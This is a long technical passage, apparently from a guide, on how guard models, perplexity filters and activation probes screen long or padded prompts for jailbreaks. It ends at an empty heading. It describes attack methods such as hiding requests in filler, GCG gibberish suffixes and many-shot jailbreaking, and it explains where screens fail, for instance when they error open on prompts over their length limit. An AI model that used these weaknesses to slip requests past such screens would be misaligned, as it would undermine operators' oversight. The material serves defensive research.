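### Sharpening attention instead of cutting

Chen and colleagues also tried a remedy that does not split the prompt. It acts on the attention heads that best detect harmful passages.

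An attention head computes a raw score for each token and gives the token a weight proportional to *e* raised to that score. Dividing the raw scores by a number below 1, called the temperature, increases the differences between them. At a temperature of 0.5, the ratio between any two weights is squared.

In the earlier illustration, each token of the jam request had 20 times the weight of a filler token, and the eight tokens together got about 1% of the attention among 16,000 tokens of filler. At a temperature of 0.5, the ratio rises from 20 to 400, so the request counts for as much as 3,200 filler tokens and gets 3,200 / 19,200, or about 17%, of the attention. The researchers changed only 1%, 5% or 10% of the heads, so the effect on the model as a whole is smaller.

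The method needs no labels when it runs, because the heads already give more weight to the harmful passage and the temperature strengthens that preference. The guard model can also connect the end of the prompt with the beginning, and the method takes little more computation than an ordinary scan. However, the operator needs access to the model's internal calculations, which commercial services normally do not provide. The method also recovered less than segmenting did. At 32,768 words, its best setting reached an F1 of 56.2, compared with 78.1 for 256-word segments.

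### Choosing a setting by length

Since the best setting varied with length, Chen and colleagues built a lookup table for each guard model. It lists the setting that worked best at each of eight lengths, separately for prompts and answers. One of the possible settings is "do nothing".

The guard model first scans each new text in full. If it flags the text, the procedure ends. Otherwise, the software looks up the text's length and applies the setting listed for it, which may be a segment size or a temperature. Because the guard model scans the full text first, segmenting never turns a correct flag into a miss.

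The researchers fitted the tables on 70% of their Wikipedia texts and tested them on the remaining 30% and four other collections. Two contain jailbreak prompts, from NINJA (described earlier) and from many-shot jailbreaking, which fills a prompt with examples of an assistant answering harmful questions before asking the attacker's own question. The other two contain long answers. The table gives recall on NINJA and the average gain over all five test sets.

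| Guard model | NINJA, original | With segments | With sharpening | Average gain, segments | Average gain, sharpening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 60.3% | 99.3% | 80.7% | +26.4 | +11.5 |
| NemotronGuardV2 | 35.2% | 67.7% | 53.0% | +40.0 | +28.1 |
| NemotronGuardV3 | 53.5% | 70.0% | 66.6% | +40.0 | +26.8 |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 72.7% | 78.4% | 74.4% | +22.7 | +6.2 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen (strict) | 92.5% | 96.4% | 95.7% | +1.8 | +1.6 |
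| PolyGuard | 75.7% | 75.7% | 80.6% | −0.1 | +1.3 |
| Average | 65.0% | 81.3% | 75.2% | +21.8 | +12.6 |

The headline gains of about 22 and 13 points average F1 on three test sets with recall on two, and two of the five sets concern answers, which an input screen never receives. The NINJA columns are more useful for padded prompts. Segmenting raised average recall there by about 16 points but still left almost one attack in five undetected.

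Segmenting also raised recall on many-shot jailbreaking from 73.6% to 100%, but that was an easier task because the text around the attacker's question is also harmful, so many segments contain something to flag. The set has no harmless prompts, so this result doesn't measure false alarms.

YuFeng-XGuard's gain comes mostly from this set. Its original recall was 10.6%, because in 88% of cases the examples in the prompt led it to produce output that the test software could not read as a verdict. On the other four test sets, its average gain from segmenting was 6 points.

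PolyGuard and Qwen3Guard gained almost nothing from either remedy. Both had kept most of their recall at moderate lengths, so there was less to recover. PolyGuard's recall on NINJA was identical with and without segments, possibly because its lookup table selected "do nothing" for prompts of those lengths. Its F1 fell slightly on the two sets of long answers. Before adopting a remedy, an operator should measure how much recall their guard model loses when filler is added.

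The lookup table contributed little. Averaged over all five test sets, the score rose from 61.8 to 82.2 with one fixed segment size, and to 83.6 with the full procedure. On NINJA the two methods differed by less than a point. Using one segment size for every prompt gives an operator most of the benefit and is easier to maintain.

Segmenting also helped when the researchers replaced Wikipedia with other filler. It helped most with conversation, the filler that hid requests best, raising average F1 from 47.0 to 71.0. Average F1 rose from 67.9 to 80.0 for code and from 57.4 to 74.1 for Chinese text. Sharpening helped with all three fillers too, by 8.6 to 12.0 points.

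### What a cut loses

A segment that is harmless by itself can be harmful in context. Suppose a user pastes a plum jam recipe with the quantities removed, adds twenty pages of travel writing, and ends with "Now fill in the blanks in the text above." A trailing window contains only travel writing and an instruction that looks harmless. Segment scoring has a better chance because one segment includes the recipe, but the guard model scores that segment without seeing the instruction to complete it.

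Many ordinary endings, such as "Translate this," "continue" and "now do this for the text above," are as harmful or harmless as the text they refer to. Overlapping windows don't help if the ending and that text are more than one window apart.

The reverse also happens. If a character in a novel asks for a jam recipe, a segment with only that line of dialogue can look like a request from the user, even when the user only wants a summary of the chapter. If the guard model had scored the whole prompt, it could have used the final instruction to identify the dialogue as a quotation.

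The Wikipedia tests barely measure this problem, because each harmful sample was complete on its own, so removing the filler took away nothing the guard model needed. Segmenting may help less than the published averages suggest on real prompts, where the request and the pasted text depend on each other.

Scoring the whole prompt as well as its segments preserves some of the lost context, which is a good reason to keep the first scan in Chen and colleagues' procedure even though it added little in their tests. This works only if the prompt fits the guard model's window. For longer prompts, an operator could attach the last hundred or so tokens of the prompt to every segment, so that the guard model receives "fill in the blanks in the text above" together with the damaged recipe. This design is plausible but untested, and it uses up part of every window.

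### Keeping instructions out of the window

A protected model usually receives a system prompt along with the user's text. The system prompt contains instructions from the application's developer that the user doesn't see. If the software measures the guard model's window on the combined text, these instructions can take up some of the window even though they don't need screening.

If the system prompt is 3,000 tokens long, a rule that keeps the first 4,096 tokens leaves 1,096 for the user. A system prompt that reads "Never give anyone a recipe for plum jam" may also raise the harm score of every prompt that comes with it.

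Cutting in the wrong place can remove part of the guard model's own instructions. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024), a study of how quickly a screen can adapt to new jailbreaks, used Llama Guard 2 as its guard model, with a limit of 8,192 tokens. When a prompt and the guard model's template together exceeded this limit, the researchers removed the middle of the prompt to preserve the instructions at the beginning and end of the template.

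Cutting the middle of a long prompt preserves the guard model's ability to give a verdict, but it can also remove a harmful request before scoring. If the template takes up 500 tokens of an 8,192-token limit, 7,692 remain for the user's text, and a 10,000-token prompt loses 2,308. If the software keeps equal amounts from each end, it removes tokens 3,847 to 6,154, along with any request they contain. Peng and colleagues mention the cut as a technical detail and did not test its effect on detection.

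Once the software has isolated the user's text, it should tokenize that text with the guard model's own tokenizer, since different models divide the same text differently. It then subtracts the template's length from the guard model's limit to get *W*, cuts the text into segments, and wraps each one in a complete copy of the template. In a conversation, the operator also has to decide whether to screen only the user's latest message or all the earlier ones too. Screening only the latest message misses a request that refers back to something the user pasted earlier.

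Some guard models don't need a template. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* describes a model that takes a plain string and returns one of two labels, "benign" or "malicious". Almost all of its context window is available for the user's text, although the window is small.

### Length limits in current products

An operator who uses a ready-made screen has to work within its length limit. Products differ both in how long a prompt they accept and in how they handle one that is too long.

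| Product | Limit for one check | Longer prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | 512 tokens | The operator has to split them |
| Azure Prompt Shields | 10,000 characters | The request fails with an error |
| Google Model Armor, jailbreak filter | 65,536 tokens | The service reports a skipped check if it finds nothing |

Prompt Shields is Microsoft's service for detecting jailbreaks and instructions hidden in documents. Microsoft's *What is Azure AI Content Safety?* gives its limit as 10,000 characters per prompt, or very roughly 2,500 tokens of English, so the 10,000-token prompt in the example would need about four separate checks. An early preview of the documentation, *Prompt Shields*, said that anything longer would produce an error. TrueFoundry, whose software connects applications to language models, still says that prompts over the limit fail unless something splits them first.

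An error is better than silent truncation only if the application acts on it. If the application still processes the prompt when the safety service returns an error, an attacker can bypass the screen by adding filler until the prompt exceeds 10,000 characters.

AISIX, a gateway that passes requests from applications to language models, splits long prompts itself. According to its documentation, *Azure AI Content Safety Guardrails*, it sends every piece to Microsoft's service in a separate call of at most 10,000 characters. By default, it blocks the prompt if the service fails or takes too long. The time limit applies to each call, so checking a prompt with many pieces can take much longer than the configured limit.

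Splitting by characters is convenient but can cut through a word. A request that crosses the boundary also reaches the service in two parts unless the pieces overlap. An operator who does the splitting can end each piece at a sentence somewhat short of the limit and repeat its last few sentences at the start of the next. With a limit of 10,000 characters and an overlap of 1,500, each piece starts at most 8,500 characters after the one before, so any request of up to 1,501 characters fits inside one of them.

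## Telling noise and filler from the request

A fixed window rarely matches the length of the request, so it usually includes some padding, which dilutes the score. A screen that finds where the padding stops can send the guard model little besides the request. To find that point, it can use boundaries the application has recorded or measure how repetitive or predictable each stretch of text is.

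### Boundaries the application already knows

Chat software records where each message starts, and software that accepts attachments records which text came from a file. If a user attaches a long travel diary and types "Give me a recipe for plum jam", the screen can score the typed text separately from the diary.

Google took a similar approach to instructions hidden in material that an AI assistant retrieves. One filter in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) scored only the retrieved email, the part an outsider could have written.

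Recorded message boundaries don't help when the user pastes the diary and the request into one message. The screen also has to get these boundaries from the application's own records, because an attacker can type text that looks like the start of a new message.

### Repetition and compression

Compression programs shrink repetitive text, so compressed size is a cheap test for repeated padding. The program gzip, as *Training LLMs over Neurally Compressed Text* (2024) explains, replaces repeated strings with pointers to an earlier copy and then encodes the result more compactly. The compression ratio is

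*R* = compressed size / original size

In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026), human-written text had an average compression ratio (compressed size divided by original size) of 0.54. Three thousand copies of the letter x shrink to a few dozen bytes, a ratio of about 0.01. To find the end of such padding, a programmer can compress the prompt in equal-length pieces and look for the last piece whose ratio is far below that of prose. The request probably starts in that piece or just after it.

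Compression is much worse at detecting random characters. A random lowercase letter needs about 4.7 bits, and a plain text file uses 8 bits per letter, so random letters compress to about 0.6 of their original size. Machine-written prose in the same study averaged 0.59, so the compression ratio barely distinguishes the two.

*Broken-Token* (2025) proposes another low-compute measure, the average number of characters per token. A tokenizer has single tokens for strings that were common in its training text. The word "recipe" may be one token, while six random letters may take four. Encoded or scrambled text therefore has fewer characters per token than ordinary prose, and the screen can measure this without running a language model.

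### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. For a text of *n* tokens,

PPL = exp( −(1/*n*) × Σ log *p*(*x*ₜ | earlier tokens) )

where *p* is the probability that the model gave to each token before reading it, and the sum covers all *n* tokens. The probabilities below are invented.

| Text | Probability of each token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| "Give me a recipe" | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4, 1/8 | 4 |
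| Four random tokens | 1/1,024 each | 1,024 |

A perplexity of 4 means the model predicted the text about as well as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens at each step.

A short stretch of noise has little effect on the average perplexity of a long prompt. If 380 tokens have a perplexity of 4 and 20 have a perplexity of 1,024, the perplexity of all 400 is only 5.3. *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (2025) gives this as the reason for measuring perplexity in windows. A ten-token window inside the noise still has a perplexity of 1,024.

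The idea of screening prompts by perplexity goes back to Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*. They tested it on GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), an attack that searches for gibberish to append to a harmful request so that the protected model answers instead of refusing. They split each prompt into windows of ten tokens and flagged it if any window's perplexity exceeded the highest found in any window of a set of harmful requests without gibberish.

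This filter caught every GCG prompt in their main test. It also flagged about 9% of ordinary instructions on average, ranging from 2.5% to 16% depending on the language model that computed the perplexity. Jain and colleagues considered this too many to block outright and suggested sending flagged prompts to other defences. Their threshold also guarantees that the filter passes every plain harmful request in the set they used to choose that threshold. Perplexity detects strange text, so it is poorly suited to finding a plainly worded request such as "Give me a recipe for plum jam".

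Repeated noise can also get past the perplexity filter. After a few dozen copies of the letter x, a language model predicts the next one with near certainty, so the padding has very low perplexity. Compression easily detects this kind of noise.

### Noise before the request and noise after it

GCG puts its noise at the opposite end from the padded prompts that a trailing window is meant to catch.

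| | Noise, then request | Request, then noise |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the noise | To make the guard model miss the request | To make the protected model answer it |
| End of the prompt | Ordinary | Strange |
| Text the guard model should score | What follows the noise | What precedes the noise |

A detector of odd endings catches the GCG prompt but misses the padded one, because the padded prompt ends in a normal English sentence. A trailing window catches the padded prompt but can miss the GCG prompt, because enough gibberish after the request pushes the request out of the window.

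One way to handle noise at the end of a prompt is to try every possible boundary between the request and the noise. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) describes a method called erase-and-check, which removes one token from the end, then two, and so on up to a limit *d*. The guard model scores the full prompt and every shortened version, and the screen blocks the prompt if the model rates any of them harmful. If the noise is at most *d* tokens long, one version is exactly the request without the noise, so recall is at least as high as on requests that had no noise added.

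This takes 21 runs for a 20-token suffix. Removing tokens from the front in the same way would expose a request hidden after 9,992 tokens of noise, but would take 9,993 runs. Screening prompts with long padding requires a way to find the boundary in fewer runs.

### NVIDIA's perplexity checks

NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's library for adding screens to language-model applications, includes two perplexity checks. Both use GPT-2 Large, an old and fairly small language model. NVIDIA's *Jailbreak Protection* gives the default settings and results.

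| Check | Flags a prompt if | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix and suffix perplexity | The perplexity of either end is above 1,845.65 | 49 of 50 GCG prompts | 0.04% |
| Length per perplexity | Length divided by perplexity is above 89.79 | 31.19% of mixed jailbreaks | 7.44% |

The first check is closer to end-only screening than the second. It applies to prompts of more than 20 words, counting anything between spaces as a word. The documentation does not give the number of words in the prefix or suffix, so an operator has to read the code before relying on this check for padded prompts.

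The check's recall doesn't show how well it works on new attacks, because NVIDIA set the threshold at the second-lowest perplexity among the same 50 GCG prompts used to measure recall. That guaranteed the check would catch 49 of them. The worked example in NVIDIA's tutorial *Use Jailbreak Detection Heuristics* is also a harmful request followed by gibberish.

The check also scores the prefix, so it can flag a prompt that opens with random characters. It doesn't locate the request, and it would probably miss a prompt that opens with repeated characters or has noise in the middle.

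The second check instead gives higher scores to longer, more predictable prompts. A text with a perplexity of 20 crosses the threshold at a length of about 1,800. The documentation doesn't give the unit, but if it is characters, 1,800 is about 300 English words. The check could therefore flag a jam request that follows several pages of fluent filler, but it would also flag those pages without the request.

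### Removing a strange suffix

*Adversarial Suffix Filtering* (Khachaturov and Mullins, 2025) describes a method that removes the noise and passes the rest of the prompt to the protected model. The Segment Any Text model first divides the prompt into sentence-like segments without depending on punctuation, which gibberish often lacks or misuses. A BERT classifier then labels each segment as ordinary or part of an adversarial suffix.

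The classifier's training data paired harmless instructions with machine-generated suffixes from a pool of about 419,000. Two rules correct its likely mistakes. If the classifier flags a single segment between two ordinary ones, the software treats it as ordinary. The software also ignores flagged segments that contain only the word "question" or "answer". It then deletes the remaining flagged segments or raises a warning.

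The classifier reached an F1 of 98.4% on unseen segments. The researchers then measured how often attacks succeeded with and without the filter. They tried 20 suffixes on each harmful request and counted a success if any of them worked. "Improved" means a later version of the program that generated the suffixes.

| Protected model | Attack success without filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (7B) | 81.1% | 1.8% |
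| Llama 2 (7B), improved attack | 93.1% | 4.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 92.1% | 16.9% |
| GPT-4, improved attack | 18.4% | 3.9% |

According to the abstract, the filter reduces attack success to below 4%, but this is not true of GPT-3.5. In one failure, the filter removed most of the gibberish but left the words "involves grammar" after the request, and GPT-3.5 still answered. Khachaturov and Mullins attribute this to the model's weak safety training. But the example also shows that an attack can still work when the filter misjudges where the request ends by only two ordinary-looking words.

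The filter removed the whole suffix and nothing else in 76.4% of cases, and deleted the entire prompt in 2.9%. On GPT-3.5, it also reduced the success rates of two attacks designed to evade perplexity filters through repetition, from 80% to 18% and from 78% to 16%, though this test used only 50 prompts.

On harmless tasks, the change in accuracy ranged from a gain of 0.8% to a loss of 5.1%. The largest loss was on a test of commonsense reasoning, and a drop of that size matters to users who have done nothing wrong, although the researchers call the effect minimal.

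The filter is a poor fit for requests hidden after noise. The suffix always comes last in its training examples, and its rule about isolated segments keeps a strange passage in the middle of a prompt. The paper leaves noise at the beginning to future work. An operator who scores segments could still use the segmentation step to split prompts between sentences.

### Finding the token where the text changes

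In *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026) look for a lasting change in entropy instead of a single strange window. Entropy measures how uncertain the protected model is about the next token. The software uses the system prompt's median entropy as a baseline. It subtracts this baseline from the entropy at each user token and divides by a measure of how much the system prompt's entropy varies. The result, *Z*, is positive where the model is more uncertain than this baseline.

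The detector keeps a running total that cannot fall below zero:

*W*ₜ = max(0, *W*ₜ₋₁ + *Z*ₜ)

It raises an alarm when *W* reaches a threshold, and it places the start of the suffix just after the last token where *W* was zero. The following example uses invented numbers and a threshold of 5.

| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Z* | −0.5 | 0.2 | −0.4 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
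| *W* | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 5.3 |

The alarm comes at token 6, and the estimated start of the suffix is token 4.

A test of the running total used 1,012 prompts with adversarial suffixes, many written to read fluently, and 1,012 harmless prompts chosen to have similar perplexity. Whole-prompt perplexity did no better than chance. On Llama 2 (7B), the running total reached an F1 of 0.82, against 0.74 for the best windowed perplexity filter. On five other models, its F1 advantage ranged from almost nothing to about 0.06.

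The detector also located the suffix more accurately than windowed perplexity. On Llama 2, it fired inside the suffix and not before it in 79.6% of the prompts it flagged, compared with 17% to 46% for windowed perplexity. The other 20.4% were harmless prompts, so the detector fired in the right place on every attack it caught.

The gain came mainly from the running total. Applying it to each token's negative log probability, the quantity that perplexity averages, raised F1 further, to 0.87.

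This is the most promising published method for finding a boundary, but it finds where strange text starts after an ordinary request. Alshaalan and Rodrigues leave the reverse case, where strange text comes at the start of a prompt, to future work. An operator could compute the total backwards from the last token to find where noise ends and the request begins, though this is untested. Long runs of a repeated character would need a separate check, because the model soon gives the next token a very high probability and *Z* turns negative.

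### Fluent filler and strange but harmless text

All of these measures depend on how text is written, so they can miss fluent filler, which is written normally. When a prompt moves from a travel diary to a request about jam, the topic changes but the perplexity and compressibility may not. The Wikipedia passages that hid requests so well from guard models would look ordinary on every measure except NVIDIA's length check.

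Tests on readable attacks support this. *Detecting Language Model Attacks* (2023), an early study of perplexity filtering, found that adding prompt length as a second signal improved detection of machine-generated suffixes but didn't help with jailbreaks written by people. Google's perplexity filter worked extremely well against gibberish but poorly against readable attacks. Pratap and colleagues ran a filter with a ten-token window on fluent jailbreaks and got no detections in 3,000 records. Those records cover only 100 prompts, each counted once for each combination of six protected models and five thresholds, and the prompts used role-play and similar tricks instead of padding. Still, the filter was useless against this kind of text, since it flagged nothing at any threshold.

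Harmless text can look stranger than an attack.

| Harmless text | Likely measurement | Possible mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Server log with repeated messages | Very low compression ratio | The screen treats it as repeated padding |
| Source code or a table of figures | High perplexity | The screen treats it as random noise |
| A message in English and Polish | High perplexity, few characters per token | The screen treats it as noise or encoded text |

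NVIDIA warns that both of its checks will flag significantly more harmless prompts when those prompts contain code or languages other than English. Alshaalan and Rodrigues advise operators to check false positive rates separately for different languages and subjects, and not to base a decision on their detector alone.

These mistakes matter less if the screen uses a boundary only to choose an additional passage to score. Suppose a user pastes a server log and asks, "Why did this crash?" If the screen misclassifies the log as padding, the guard model scores the question alone in addition to the whole prompt, which adds one short run. If the screen instead blocked the prompt or deleted the log because of the same error, the user would not get an answer.

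An extra score is not enough to handle noise after the request, because the noise targets the protected model. If the guard model classifies a cleaned prompt as harmless but the application forwards the original, the gibberish still reaches the protected model. The application should forward the version that the guard model approved, or hold the prompt for a closer check.

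## Reading a verdict from the model's state at the last token

With a probe, there is no need to choose which part of the prompt to score. The protected model has to process the whole prompt before it can answer, and the probe uses some of the model's activations to compute a harm score with little extra computation. This works only if the activations at the chosen position contain enough information for a verdict, which is less likely for long prompts.

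### Hidden states and probes

A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, called a hidden state, and updates it in each layer. Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, has 32 layers and 2,560 numbers in each state. Attention is causal, so a token's state can reflect only that token and the ones before it. In "Give me a recipe for plum jam", the state at "recipe" can reflect "Give me a" but not "plum jam", and only the last token's state can reflect the whole sentence.

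A linear probe turns one of these states into a probability:

*p* = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

Here *h* is the hidden state, *w* is a list of weights of the same length, and *b* is a constant. To get *w* · *h*, the software multiplies each number in the state by its weight and adds up the results. The function σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)) also turned a guard model's margin into a harm score. To train the probe, a programmer runs labelled prompts through the language model, stores the states, and adjusts *w* and *b* until harmful prompts score high and harmless ones score low, leaving the language model unchanged.

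Suppose a state had only two numbers, *h* = (0.8, −0.5), with *w* = (2, −1) and *b* = −0.6. Then *z* = 1.6 + 0.5 − 0.6 = 1.5, and *p* is 0.82. The state (1.8, 1.5) also gives *z* = 3.6 − 1.5 − 0.6 = 1.5, because the decrease in the second term offsets the increase in the first. The probe gives both states the same score, so a state can contain information that does not affect the score.

The last token's state may also not be enough because a language model is trained to predict the next token, which doesn't require a record of everything harmful in the prompt. The state is also the same size after 100,000 tokens as after ten, and filler competes for attention, as it does in guard models.

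### The case for the last token

The best-known result in favour comes from Chrabąszcz, Wójcik and colleagues (2025), in *Maybe I Should Not Answer That, But*, using the open model Mistral-7B. They trained a detector so that they could send only dangerous prompts to a safety-tuned version of the model. The training data came from WildJailbreak, a collection of safe and unsafe instructions, about half of which involve jailbreaks. They tested the detector on other WildJailbreak prompts and on MMLU-Redux, a set of multiple-choice exam questions that no screen should flag.

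The last token of each prompt was the marker that closes the user's instruction. The detector passed the final layer's state at this marker to a small neural network with one hidden layer, which is more flexible than a linear probe. For comparison, the researchers trained a two-layer transformer on the final layer's states at every position.

| Detector | Accuracy on WildJailbreak | Exam questions wrongly flagged |
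|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 56% | 1% |
| Mistral, asked whether the prompt is safe | 84% | 2% |
| Small network, last token only | 87% | 1% |
| Two-layer transformer, all tokens | 95% | 15% |

Chrabąszcz and colleagues conclude that the last token is enough. Their result shows that a single state can contain a good deal of information about safety, but it doesn't show that the other positions add nothing. The transformer caught more but raised more false alarms, and the published figures cover only one threshold for each detector, so either might perform better at equal false positive rates.

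The test was also fairly easy. The small network, unlike Llama Guard, had trained on prompts from the same collection as the test prompts, and exam questions look very different from requests for help with a crime. The researchers did not test prompts padded with filler.

Two other findings support using probes in general. Linear probes on each layer detected unsafe prompts accurately from about the 15th layer onwards, so a verdict is available halfway through the model's computation. Mistral classified most of the unsafe prompts correctly when prompted to judge them, but gave unsafe answers to about half of the test prompts when responding normally. A probe may therefore detect harmful prompts that the protected model fails to refuse.

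### Jailbreaks that the last token misses

A harder test is whether a probe trained without any jailbreaks can detect them. Doda (2026), in *Before the Last Token*, ran this test on three open models, training the probes on the last-token states of plain harmful and harmless prompts. Doda then put harmful requests that the probes had not seen into jailbreak templates, which made 900 prompts. Doda measured the false positive rate on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as questions about killing a computer process.

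| Measure | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral-7B | OLMo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, plain requests | 95.0% | 94.6% | 95.0% |
| Recall, jailbreaks | 72.2% | 86.9% | 63.6% |
| False positive rate, XSTest | 23.0% | 32.5% | 36.0% |

The jailbreaks contain the same requests as the plain prompts, so the templates caused the drop. Lowering the threshold would catch more jailbreaks but also raise the already high false positive rate.

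A larger probe didn't reliably help. These probes first reduce the state to 64 numbers. Using 1,024 instead raised recall on jailbreaks by six points for Llama, hardly changed it for Mistral, and lowered it by eight points for OLMo.

Doda then compared the average state of the missed jailbreaks with that of harmless prompts. Measured by squared length, 96% to 98% of the difference was in directions that the probe ignores, as was the difference between the two states above that got the same score. The ignored part could encode harm, but it could just as well encode the template.

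Doda ran the same probe at every position of the missed jailbreaks to see whether it could detect the request earlier in the prompt. The software could find the original wording of the request in 279 of the 696 misses, and in all 279, the probe scored at least one token of the request as harmful. On Llama, the highest score within the request was typically 0.998, compared with 0.174 at the last token.

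This is doubtful evidence that the model noticed the request and then lost track of it. When Doda used the highest score at any position, the screen flagged every jailbreak but also every XSTest prompt. Because the probe gives a high score somewhere in every harmless prompt, a high score inside a request does not necessarily mean that it detected anything.

A likely reason is that these probes were trained only on last tokens. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), which compared ways of reading concepts from a model's states, found that weights fitted at the last token do not transfer well to scoring every token. Training on every position might work better, but that study did not include it.

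Doda's alternative was to look at how the states change over the course of the prompt. The method first compresses each state to 64 numbers. It then fits two statistical models of how these numbers tend to change from token to token, one on plain harmful prompts and one on harmless prompts. Each is a hidden Markov model, which treats a sequence as switching between a few unseen conditions (here two), each with its own typical values. The score for a prompt of *T* tokens is

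*s* = (1 / *T*) × [log *p*(states | harmful) − log *p*(states | harmless)]

A positive score means that the sequence fits the harmful model better. Doda chose the threshold from the plain training prompts alone.

This trajectory model detected between 97.0% and 98.1% of the jailbreaks, including 652 of the 696 that the last-token probes missed. Its false positive rate on XSTest was 9.5% for Llama, 15.0% for Mistral and 6.0% for OLMo, in each case less than half the rate of the last-token probes.

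The improvement is large, but Doda presents the method as a diagnostic tool, not a finished detector. The test had no harmless requests in jailbreak templates, so the trajectory model may be reacting partly to the templates. The formula also divides by the length of the prompt, so a long stretch of filler could outweigh a short request.

### Ways to combine scores

Pooling means combining the information from many positions into one score. Suppose a probe has computed a score *z* at each of six tokens, and the screen blocks a prompt if the pooled score is at least 1, which corresponds to a probability of 0.73. The last column shows the highest average score for any pair of neighbouring tokens. The numbers are invented.

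| Prompt | Scores at the six tokens | Last token | Mean | Maximum | Highest two-token mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request at the end | −2, −2, −2, −2, 3, 3 | 3 | −0.33 | 3 | 3 |
| Request in the middle | −2, −2, 3, 3, −2, −2 | −2 | −0.33 | 3 | 3 |
| Harmless, one alarming word | −2, −2, 3, −2, −2, −2 | −2 | −1.17 | 3 | 0.5 |

Reading the last token detects the request only when it comes at the end. The mean misses both requests, and the maximum detects both but also flags the harmless prompt. Only the windowed mean classifies all three prompts correctly, though it would flag a harmless prompt with two alarming words in a row. In a real model, the last token could do better on the second prompt, because attention can carry information about the request to the end.

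The mean and the maximum both become less reliable as prompts get longer. With eight request tokens scoring 3 and 3,992 filler tokens scoring −2, the mean is −1.99, almost the same as the −2 for filler alone. The maximum is still 3, but every extra token adds another chance of a false alarm. If one harmless token in 10,000 scored 3 at random, the maximum would flag 1% of harmless 100-token prompts and 63% of harmless 10,000-token prompts.

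Most studies of pooling report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. If three harmful prompts score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 and two harmless ones score 0.5 and 0.1, the harmful prompt scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The measure doesn't depend on where the threshold is set.

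No pooling rule is best for every task. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise conversations in which a bad answer could do serious damage. The last-token probe did consistently badly, and probes that averaged over all the tokens did best. The researchers suggest that the stakes often depend on context from the whole conversation.

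In a test with 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.998 for the mean across tokens and 0.718 for the final token. The test used Mamba, a language model without attention, so the result may not apply to ordinary chatbots. Outside safety, *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) found that the last token was best for detecting environmental content, while the maximum across tokens was best for social and governance content.

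He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, address false alarms caused by a few alarming words, such as technical terms in a biologist's ordinary questions. They score both the user's prompt and the model's answer, and average the token scores in 16-token windows. They then average the eight highest windows instead of relying mainly on the highest one. They also train the probe to avoid isolated peaks on harmless text. At a 1% false positive rate, they report a 35.55% improvement in recall over strong earlier probes.

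Averaging several windows lowers the score of a request at the very end of a prompt. Suppose each token of the jam request scores 1 and every other token scores 0. If the request is in the middle, at least eight windows contain all eight of its tokens, and the pooled score is 8 / 16, or 0.5. If the request ends the text, only one window contains all of it, the next seven contain from seven of its tokens down to one, and the pooled score falls to 0.28. In He and colleagues' tests, the model's answer follows the prompt, so more windows contain the request, but a screen that runs before the model answers has only a few formatting tokens after the request.

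### Gemini and prompts of 900,000 tokens

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested pooling on much longer prompts. Their probes screen prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash for requests for help with cyberattacks. The long harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens and combined ordinary coding requests with public code. The team built the long attacks similarly, putting the harmful request at the start, at the end, or just before the last block of code.

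The researchers trained all but one of the probes below only on short prompts, and set the thresholds on prompts without long filler. An attention probe learns which tokens to weight more heavily when it averages the token scores.

| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
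| Linear probe, highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention probe, switched to maximum scores | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Attention probe, highest ten-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe, trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify the prompt | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

The first two probes worked reasonably well on short prompts but failed almost completely on long ones. Learned weights did not prevent this, because they are still shared among hundreds of thousands of tokens. Switching to the maximum caught every long attack but also flagged nearly half of the long harmless prompts.

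The ten-token window avoided both problems. The probe takes a weighted average within each window and keeps the highest, so distant filler cannot dilute the score and a single odd token has less influence. Training an attention probe on long prompts gave similar results but took 22 times the resources. Kramár and colleagues used the windowed probe in their later experiments, and their findings informed the probes Google now runs in Gemini.

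This is the best evidence that a probe can find a short request in a very long prompt. It doesn't settle whether reading only the last token works, because none of the probes in the main results does that. The figures also combine results for the three places where the request could appear, so they don't show whether requests at the end were easier to catch.

Short windows can miss a request spread over many messages, because it may not have any ten-token stretch that looks harmful. In conversations that turned malicious over several messages, the windowed probe missed 26% of attacks, while Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 14% when it classified the conversation itself.

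### A last-token screen on long prompts

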